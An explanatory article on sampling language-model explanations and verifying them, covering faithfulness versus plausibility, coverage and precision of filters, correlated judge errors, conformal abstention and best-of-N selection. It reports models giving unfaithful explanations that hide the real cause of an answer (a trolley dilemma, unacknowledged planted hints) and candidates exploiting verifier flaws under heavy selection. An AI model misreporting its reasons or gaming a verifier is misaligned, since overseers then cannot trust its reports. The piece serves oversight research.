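# Generating explanations with language models and verifying them: when a check makes them trustworthy

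## What it means to generate explanations and then verify them

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that replies to text with text. Generating explanations and verifying them means asking the model many times why it gave a certain output, or why that output is right, then checking each reply and discarding those that fail. The replies can differ because the model usually picks each word partly by chance. Software engineers do much the same when they sample many programs and keep those that pass the tests. Google's AlphaEvolve system looks for better solutions to mathematical problems using a method that Jason Wei calls guess-and-check in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

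Overseers have the most at stake in a model's explanations. They are the people who have to decide whether to rely on the model, such as a doctor reading its diagnosis or a researcher testing it before release. They need to know when a reply that passed a check deserves more trust than an unchecked one.

### The parts of the method

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave models a person's age and level of education and had them predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a model gets a 28-year-old with a high-school diploma and predicts an income under $50,000. The overseer asks why, several times, and gets these replies:

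- People without a degree mostly earn less than that.
- At 28 a person is early in a career, and pay rises with experience.
- Neither fact would have settled it alone; the two together did.
- With a bachelor's degree, the prediction would have been over $50,000.

The replies are invented, but real models do vary like this. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, points out that the same input can produce different outputs across runs, and that the explanations vary too.

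The model is the generator, each of its replies is a candidate, and the candidates together make up the pool. A verifier accepts, rejects or scores candidates, and it can be a program, a proof checker, a second model or a person with a table of wages. A selection rule then uses the verdicts to choose one answer to return. A first-pass filter keeps sampling until a candidate passes, then returns it. Best-of-N draws a fixed number N of candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

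The remaining part is the option of returning nothing, which is easy to forget. Best-of-N with no minimum score always returns a candidate, even when all of them are bad. A filter with no limit on attempts keeps running until a candidate passes. In both cases, the mere fact that the procedure returned an explanation is uninformative, because it would have returned one regardless.

### Justifying an output and explaining it

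The reply about people without a degree can be read as a justification, meaning an argument that the prediction is right, or as an explanation of why the model made that prediction. An overseer can check the justification without examining the model, by looking up what 28-year-olds with a high-school diploma earn. Wage data doesn't help check the explanation, because the explanation is a claim about the model.

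A valid justification can be completely unfaithful as an explanation. Suppose the overseer re-runs the model on altered versions of the person, each in a fresh conversation so that the earlier answer cannot influence the new one. With the age held at 28, the prediction stays under $50,000 for both a bachelor's degree and a doctorate. With the degree held fixed and the age raised to 45, the prediction changes. For this person, then, the prediction depended on age. The argument about degrees is still valid, because its premise is true and supports the conclusion, but it is not why the model answered as it did.

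*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. The model chose to keep going, and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. That is a respectable argument, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, so that keeping going would kill the women, the model chose to swerve.

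A truthful explanation can also be a poor justification. If the income prediction had depended on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the form listed the facts, a truthful report of that would be a terrible justification for the prediction. A verifier that rewards good arguments would reject the report, even though it is exactly what an overseer needs to know.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and what a check establishes

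The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry most about confusing the two. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it, may be in the worst position of all. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation short enough to read leaves things out and so will depart from what the model does for some inputs. Requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out every explanation.

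Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also argue that measuring whether explanations make users better at their jobs does not test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

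The tested property is what a verifier actually establishes about a candidate, and the target property is what the overseer wants to be true of it. For the reply about degrees, checking a wage table tests whether the premise agrees with the statistics, and asking a human rater tests whether the reply convinces that rater. Re-running the model with a different degree tests whether the prediction changes on that one altered input. Only the re-run has much to do with faithfulness, and it covers only one input.

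Some such gap is hard to avoid because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One proxy, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), involves changing one factor in the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if the two results agree.

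Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) give an example of a failure on this kind of test in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. A model read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. At first it gave 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text left the matter open. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which implies being outdoors. This explanation sounds sensible, but it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the model's answer.

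A failure like that is strong evidence against an explanation, but a pass is weaker evidence for it. The test checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so an explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass, as would one that mentioned the word only to call it irrelevant.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that samples a model's responses, picks out odd behaviour, and has a second model investigate the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return, in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's parameters were called "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The investigating model concluded that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Karvonen and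 colleagues find such explanations often compelling but expect many to be partly wrong, so they score against the measured effects of the edits, not against the explanations.

### What overseers want an explanation for

The right target property depends on what the overseer intends to do. To approve a single output, the overseer may need only a sound justification. If the wage table supports the model's prediction for one person, how the model reached that prediction matters little in that case.

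Finding a model's hidden reasons requires faithful explanations, meaning ones that give the real cause of its output. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes overseers scanning explanations for signs of racial or gender bias, deception or power-seeking. A good justification that isn't the real cause does harm here, because it gives overseers a respectable argument in place of the reason they are looking for.

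An overseer may also want to predict the model's failures on new people. An incomplete explanation can still help with this. Someone who knows that age drives the income predictions will expect trouble with well-paid young graduates, whatever else the model takes into account. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish purposes of this sort, such as learning how a system works or checking that it works correctly, from justification and persuasion. They regard pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem.

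Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the reasoning text the model wrote. Only text written before the answer can be causally faithful. If the model first writes "no degree, so probably a low income" and then predicts, an overseer can alter that sentence and see whether the prediction changes. The four replies above all came after the prediction, so they could not have caused it, though any of them might still describe it correctly. Causal faithfulness is not enough by itself because, as the 2024 paper points out, a model might depend on its written reasoning while using the words in a way human readers would not recognise.

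### What a single unchecked explanation is worth

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Young also cites 2025 results from Chen and colleagues of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact figures depend on the classification method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. They also cover only one kind of omission, the failure to mention a hint that the experimenter planted, so they do not estimate how likely an ordinary explanation is to be faithful.

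Mayne, Kang and colleagues used no planted hints. They gave five models another model's explanation and had them predict what that model would do on a similar case. The explanations improved predictions on average, but 5 to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the proprietary models listed, the rate was roughly 6 to 9%.

An unchecked explanation has some value, but an overseer who has only one can't tell whether it is misleading, because misleading explanations read as well as accurate ones. Asking the model again helps a little. If one reply gives education as the whole reason for the $50,000 prediction and another gives age, at least one of them is wrong. The overseer learns much less if the replies agree, because a model can give the same plausible explanation every time even if it is wrong.

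### Is checking easier than producing?

The method rests on a hope that Jan Leike, setting out the case for OpenAI's approach to alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, puts as "evaluation is easier than generation". If that is right, people can oversee work they could not have done themselves. Wei's example is sudoku, where finding a solution takes a lot of trial and error and checking one takes a glance. Leike adds sport, consumer products and academic papers. By his reckoning a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, and separate committees still agree on acceptance 77% of the time. (Agreement is not correctness, though. Two committees can fall for the same persuasive paper.)

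Checking can also be easier than generating for language models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once, without being able to produce any. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it. But their checking was still unreliable, because when the researchers changed the facts, the models gave the new answer but went on accepting the old one.

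The principle that checking is easier than generating has exceptions. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Leike's own caveat is that material built to deceive the checker may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

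Only some explanations are easy to check. We have no correct answer to compare "Education was the reason" against, but we can test "With a bachelor's degree, the prediction would have been over $50,000" by re-running the model once with that change. In the example above, the claim fails that test. Part of the task is getting the generator to make checkable claims, much as writing test cases in advance makes a program easy to check.

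Even then, the method works only if the pool contains a candidate with the target property and the verifier tests something close to that property. The chance that the pool contains such a candidate is called coverage. If the model's output depends on age but all hundred of its replies cite education, the best possible result is to return nothing. If the verifier tests something too far from the target property, it accepts false positives, which are candidates without the property. This lowers precision, the share of accepted candidates that have the property. For example, a check against a wage table would accept the reply about degrees every time. Drawing more candidates raises coverage but also gives false positives more chances to get through, and selecting very strongly on a flawed score can leave the overseer with worse explanations than before.

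## Sampling until a candidate passes: coverage and false positives

A first-pass filter returns the first candidate that the verifier accepts. Whether that candidate deserves trust depends on how often the generator produces candidates with the target property and how often the verifier accepts candidates without it.

### Coverage

Suppose that a share p of the generator's candidates for some question are good. A single draw is then bad with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws are all bad with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the chance that at least one of them is good:

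coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.2, ten draws give coverage of 89%. If p is 0.02, ten draws give only 18%, and a hundred give 87%. If p is zero, coverage is zero however many candidates the overseer draws.

The formula holds for one question at a time. It overestimates coverage when applied to a set of questions using their average p. Suppose half the questions are easy, with p at 0.2, and half are hard, with p at 0.02. The average p of 0.11 would give 69% coverage after ten draws, but the real figure is 54% because many of the extra draws go to easy questions that already have a good candidate.

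*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves a problem 27% of the time on average. Based on its measured success rates, ten tries per problem would cover 61% of the problems. They would cover 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

So samples tend to fail together because they share the question and whatever makes the model bad at it, not because one bad sample causes the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed logs in which another small Llama model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. Its success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions.

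Much of the interest in repeated sampling goes back to 2024, when Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions per problem and found that coverage kept rising over several orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the rise is slow and steady. On any single problem, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average of that chance over a benchmark with a long tail of very hard problems falls only as a power law, so each halving requires several times as many samples in total rather than a fixed number of extra samples. Still, when Bay and Yearick re-analysed the 2024 logs, they found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had solved 98% of the MATH problems at least once in 10,000 tries.

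Questions with p at zero put a hard limit on coverage, and drawing from a second model raises that limit less when both models fail on the same questions. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent. In the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, 26 of the 500 real software issues were solved by none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

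Explanations may often be like this, since a model may have no means of reporting what drove its output.

High coverage also helps only if you can tell which candidate is good. In the logs with 256 attempts per problem, the correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. Taking a vote among the samples would therefore have missed about half of the correct answers the model had found, and recovering those takes a verifier.

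### The precision of a first-pass filter

Let t be the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Each draw ends in one of three ways. The candidate is good and passes, with probability pt; it is bad and passes, with probability (1 − p)f; or it fails, and the filter draws again. Since a failure just restarts the process, the chance that the returned candidate is good is the share of good ones among those that pass:

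precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A verifier might accept 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. On an easy question, with p at 0.2, a hundred draws contain 20 good candidates, of which 18 pass, and 80 bad ones, of which 8 pass. So 18 of the 26 accepted candidates are good, a precision of 69%. On a hard question, with p at 0.02, a thousand draws contain 20 good candidates, of which 18 pass, and 980 bad ones, of which 98 pass. Precision is 16%, so most of the candidates the verifier accepts are wrong, even though it still judges 90% of candidates correctly.

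N does not appear in the formula. On a single question, a candidate that passes on the fiftieth attempt is exactly as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. Iyengar proves a version that covers a filter with a limit of N attempts. If s is the chance that a single draw passes, the chance of returning a good candidate is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes. More attempts raise it towards 1, so the chance of success levels off at the precision. Drawing all N candidates and picking at random among those that passed has the same chance of success as taking the first one that passes.

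If the verifier never accepts a bad candidate, precision is 100% whatever the value of p, and unlimited sampling is safe. If p is zero but the verifier sometimes accepts bad candidates, precision is zero, and sampling until a candidate passes will always return a false positive.

It also helps to write the result as odds. The overseer starts with odds of p to 1 − p that a candidate is good, and a pass multiplies them by t/f, which is the evidence that the check provides. Here t/f is 9, so a pass raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4 on the easy question and from 1:49 to 9:49 on the hard one.

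### Precision over many questions

Precision over a set of questions depends on N, even though precision on a single question does not. The table shows the results for 100 questions, half easy and half hard, as the number of attempts per question increases.

| Attempts allowed | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 5 | 62 | 31 | 31 | 49% |
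| 10 | 83 | 38 | 45 | 46% |
| 20 | 96 | 42 | 54 | 44% |
| No limit | 100 | 42 | 58 | 42% |

With one attempt per question, more than two thirds of the returned answers are to easy questions, because candidates for those pass more often. With no limit, every question eventually gets an answer, so half of the answers are to hard questions, where passing is weak evidence that an answer is right. Raising the limit from ten attempts to twenty adds about three right answers and nine wrong ones.

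An overseer who measured the filter's precision with one attempt per question would get 53%, and would trust the filter too much if sampling then continued until a candidate passed.

### Adding a second check

One remedy is to require candidates to pass a second check. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, so that a bad candidate that passes one check is no more likely than other bad candidates to pass the second. Then 81% of good candidates pass both, but only 1% of bad ones do. The odds that a passing candidate is good rise by another factor of nine, which raises precision from 69% to 95% on easy questions and from 16% to 62% on hard ones.

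Now suppose the two checks share a blind spot, so the same 10% of bad candidates pass both. The second check then removes no bad candidates. If it also accepts the same good ones, precision stays at 69% and 16%. If it rejects a tenth of the remaining good ones, precision drops slightly, to 67% and 14%. The overseer therefore has no more reason to trust a candidate that passed both checks than one that passed only the first.

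Language models that check other models' answers often share their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it marked as correct the wrong answers it would have given itself.

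Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. They had models judge which of two responses was better, using response pairs with a trusted answer, and measured the correlation ρ between the judges' errors. The effective number of independent judges among n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges built from five small models, the average correlation was 0.21, so their votes held about as much independent information as those of 3.5 independent judges. This does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different providers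 did not help much, since their judgments were about as correlated as those of models from the same provider.

Whether extra judges help also depends on the questions. Iyengar compared a single model's verdict with a majority of nine votes drawn from a pool of eight judge models. The vote improves precision only if it raises the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. It didn't on a set of maths problems, where acceptance rose from 51% to 53% for wrong answers and from 93% to 96% for right ones. At least six of the eight judges had accepted a third of the wrong answers, and voting can't remove an error that most of the voters make. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

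This is a reason to combine different kinds of checks on explanations. Two models might both accept the reply about people without degrees because it sounds sensible, but the result of re-running the income model doesn't depend on how the reply sounds.

### Evidence from programming

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much sampling with an imperfect verifier can achieve. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests each. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend these with many more tests per task. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

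The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so no amount of sampling could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

The precision formula predicts something like this, because a weaker model has a lower p. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that for a verifier with a fixed error rate, the share of false positives among accepted candidates always rises as the generator gets worse.

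Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if errors are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored zero. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

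This is because tasks were mostly either very easy or very hard for a given model. The researchers describe 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with 87% of the model's programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the precision formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

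Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The first raises that probability from 42% to 83%, and the second raises it to 97%. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that passes on the third.

The best number of attempts varied between models. False positives increased much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so longer sampling was worthwhile when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain this slower increase. Much of the overall effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor.

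These results cover only models from 2024 or earlier, and the closest thing to a replication, by Iyengar, has the same limitation. He re-analysed the HumanEval and MBPP programs and also ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of harder competition tasks. He found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This need not contradict the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong.

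Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all correct programs. With those two values of f, a passing program is right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. Current models are far more capable than the models studied, so the best number of attempts will have changed. The arithmetic still applies wherever a model often fails and its verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

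Mathematics is a closer parallel to explanations because the written reasoning matters as well as the answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that an automatic check had marked correct because the final answer matched the known one. People then read each solution step by step for skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They found solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning for every model, dataset and sampling method tested. Drawing more samples raised accuracy under both automatic and human marking, but the gap between the two remained. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, as they were among the programs.

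The same study casts some doubt on coverage figures. For a model specialised in maths, coverage measured by final answers was far above the accuracy of best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring solution. The difference was much smaller when people also checked the reasoning, because some of the apparent coverage consisted of correct answers that the model had reached by bad arguments. An overseer who counts only correct final answers will therefore overestimate how often the pool contains sound reasoning.

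### When to return nothing

The penalties in the programming experiment suggest a rule for when to return a candidate. Suppose a good candidate scores 1, a bad one loses c, and returning nothing scores 0. Returning a candidate is better on average than returning nothing only if its chance of being good is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if an error loses as much as a success gains, 80% if it loses four times as much, and 91% if it loses ten times as much.

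In the worked example, a candidate that passes has a 69% chance of being correct on an easy question, which is high enough when c is 1 but not when c is 4. On a hard question the chance is 16%, which is too low in either case. The best policy would be to answer only the easy questions, but the filter usually can't tell which those are. Limiting the number of attempts is a crude substitute, since a question with many rejections is probably hard. When c is 1, the best limit for the mixed set is two attempts, and with a limit of five or more the filter does more harm than good. When c is 2, it is better not to use the filter.

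Whether a check appears to help depends on how people score the system. Iyengar counts returning nothing as a failure, as most benchmarks do. On SWE-Bench Verified, checking a single attempt with a model that judged software fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. But someone deciding whether to install a fix might accept fewer correct fixes in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

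An overseer who reads explanations has a similar choice. When the overseer is looking for hidden reasons, c is probably well above 1, because after an empty result the overseer at least knows that the reason is still unknown.

### Calibrating a threshold

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, so the overseer has to decide what score is high enough. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, set this threshold using questions with known answers, with a guarantee about the error rate. They need no assumptions about how the model works or how good the score is.

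Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply this to factual questions. The system samples several answers and picks the one that the most other samples agree with. The score is the number that agree, and if it falls below a threshold λ, the system returns nothing. To set λ, the researchers run the system on n calibration questions. Let L(λ) be the share of them on which it would give an answer and be wrong. For a tolerated risk α, they choose the lowest threshold for which

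n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

If k is the number of wrong answers, this simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, which counts the next question as another error. With 199 calibration questions and a tolerated risk of 10%, the threshold must be high enough to leave at most 19 wrong answers. With eight questions, even zero wrong answers gives 1/9, which is more than 10%, so no threshold meets the limit and the system should return nothing.

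The guarantee is that the chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. This chance is averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions, so it can be higher than α for a particular question or calibration set. The guarantee also requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. For example, the guarantee for a threshold set on income predictions doesn't extend to medical diagnoses.

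Changing the generator can also make a calibrated threshold unreliable. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 scoring models, a fixed threshold accepted more of a large Llama model's wrong answers than of a small one's. The difference disappeared when he reset the threshold for each generator to accept 90% of that generator's correct answers.

The guarantee only limits the chance, over all questions, that the system returns a wrong answer, and it counts every empty result as safe. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong meets a 10% limit, although half its answers are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses the same technique for sampled reasoning, notes that a system that never answers would also meet the limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for controlling the chance that an answer is correct given that the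 system returned one. That chance, which this section calls precision, is what someone who has received an answer needs to know.

High precision can require returning no answer to many questions. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and its overseer wants at most 10% of the returned answers to be wrong. Even if a score perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the model could return only 60 right answers and six or seven wrong ones per hundred questions. It would have to return nothing on at least a third of questions, and on more than that with a real score, which ranks answers imperfectly.

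Calibration can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build a set of candidates for each question, rejecting those that are low quality or too similar to ones already in the set, and stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They calibrate the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence so that, with high probability, the set contains at least one acceptable candidate. If no thresholds achieve this, they can decline the task. The method guarantees coverage rather than precision, so a doctor who receives four draft reports on an X-ray, at least one of which is probably acceptable, still has to work out which.

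All of these guarantees depend on the labels in the calibration set. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied systems that turn questions into database queries. A query is usually labelled correct if it returns the expected result on one database, but a query with the wrong meaning can do that by coincidence. The researchers used these labels to calibrate two models to a 10% risk, then had two experts judge the queries without seeing the labels. By the experts' judgement, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other.

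A stricter test that ran each query on several databases did not reliably identify correct answers either. The experts found errors in 15 to 18% of the answers it accepted, and no error in nearly two thirds of those it rejected.

Labels are harder to get for explanations, because nobody can look up a model's real reasons. An overseer can record whether changing the degree changed the income prediction, and calibrate a threshold on hundreds of such results. The guarantee would then limit how often the system returns an explanation that fails this test, but not how often it returns one that is unfaithful in some other way.

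## Selecting or training on the highest score

Increasing N changes the quality of what best-of-N returns, because the winner must outscore more candidates, whereas more attempts at a single question do not change the precision of a first-pass filter. If an overseer using best-of-N draws a thousand replies about the income prediction instead of ten, they get the most convincing of a thousand.

This happens only with graded scores, because with a plain pass or fail best-of-N works like a filter.

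### How far selection moves from the generator

Imagine ranking all the replies that the generator might give by their scores. Let u be a reply's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, but the winner of N draws tends to land near the top. Compared with the generator, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by

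N × u^(N − 1)

With N at 100, the reply at the very top becomes 100 times as likely, and a reply in the middle practically never wins.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, sums this up in one number. It is the average logarithm of the factor above, taken over the replies that best-of-N returns. Among those winners the average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is

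log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms this gives 0 for a single draw, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. The formula is exact if a given reply always gets the same score and no two replies tie.

If a filter accepts a share s of candidates and we draw until one passes, the divergence is log(1/s), however many draws that takes. On the easy question in the previous section, 26% of candidates passed, which gives a divergence of 1.35. The divergence of best-of-N is already higher than that at N = 10, and it grows without limit as N increases.

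The divergence measures how much selection has changed which replies the overseer sees. It depends only on N and would be the same whether the score was excellent or worthless, so it does not measure quality. A high value means a kind of reply the generator rarely gives could have become the usual one.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of 3.55 but an average true value of only 1.77. A candidate with a very high score usually has both a high true value and a lucky error, and because the two vary equally here, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

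So the winner's score is on average twice its true value, but selection still helps because that true value keeps rising with N. At N = 100, it is about 70% of the 2.51 that selecting with a perfect score would give.

Now suppose that 1% of candidates exploit a flaw in the verifier. These candidates outscore all the others but have a true value of −1, while the other 99% behave as before. An exploit need not be deliberate. If invented statistics impress a human rater, a reply containing them is an exploit even if the generator produced them by chance.

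| N | Winner's score, no exploits | Winner's true value, no exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's true value, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

At N = 100, the chance that the pool contains no exploit is 0.99^100, or 37%. The winner is worth 1.77 on average if there is no exploit and −1 if there is at least one, so the expected value is 0.37 × 1.77 − 0.63, or about 0.02. The expected value peaks at 0.92 when N is about 15. Beyond that it falls while the winning score keeps rising, so an overseer who watched only the score would think the winners were still improving.

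The two cases differ in whether the highest-scoring candidates are still good. A higher score means a higher true value on average across the whole range when errors are independent, but with exploits this holds only for the bottom 99% of candidates and fails for the top 1%. As N grows, best-of-N picks its winners from a smaller top fraction of candidates, so the verifier's accuracy on ordinary candidates matters less. Testing the verifier on a random sample may not reveal the problem, since a sample of 100 candidates has a 37% chance of containing no exploits.

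Filtering is less vulnerable to these exploits. A filter that accepts the top 10% of scores returns an exploit 10% of the time, however long it runs. The outputs it accepts have an average true value of about 1.05, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that the true quality of best-of-N output first improves and then drops as N grows when the scores come from an imperfect reward model. A reward model is trained to predict which replies people would prefer.

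### Stopping early and selecting less sharply

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where the true value starts to fall the hacking threshold. It states a theorem that the true value has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem is too broad as stated, but it holds if the true value first rises and then falls with a candidate's rank, as in the example with exploits. In that case, there is a single best N, and an overseer can search for it.

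They also study a softer form of selection. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities in proportion to

exp(λ × score)

When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If we replace the scores in the example with exploits by positions in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and set λ to 10, an exploit is selected from a pool of a thousand about 10% of the time, instead of almost always.

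Khalaf and colleagues choose N or λ with an algorithm called HedgeTune. From a sample of replies with known scores and true values, it finds the setting at which slightly more pressure would no longer raise the average true value. In one test, they took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true value among the highest-scoring ones. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft selection had an expected true value 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

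A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences generated by a larger one, which served as the ground truth. When the true value rose and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. But the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the score, in cases where the score conflicted with the true value throughout.

The weak point is that HedgeTune needs examples with known true values, which an overseer rarely has for the faithfulness of explanations.

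Softer selection has had modest results elsewhere. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-arm control model that proposed up to 75 actions at a time, from which a physics simulator with deliberate errors picked the best. Across all 60 test cases, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. More sampling can therefore help even when the verifier is flawed, but it hurt on some tasks. On one, success fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75.

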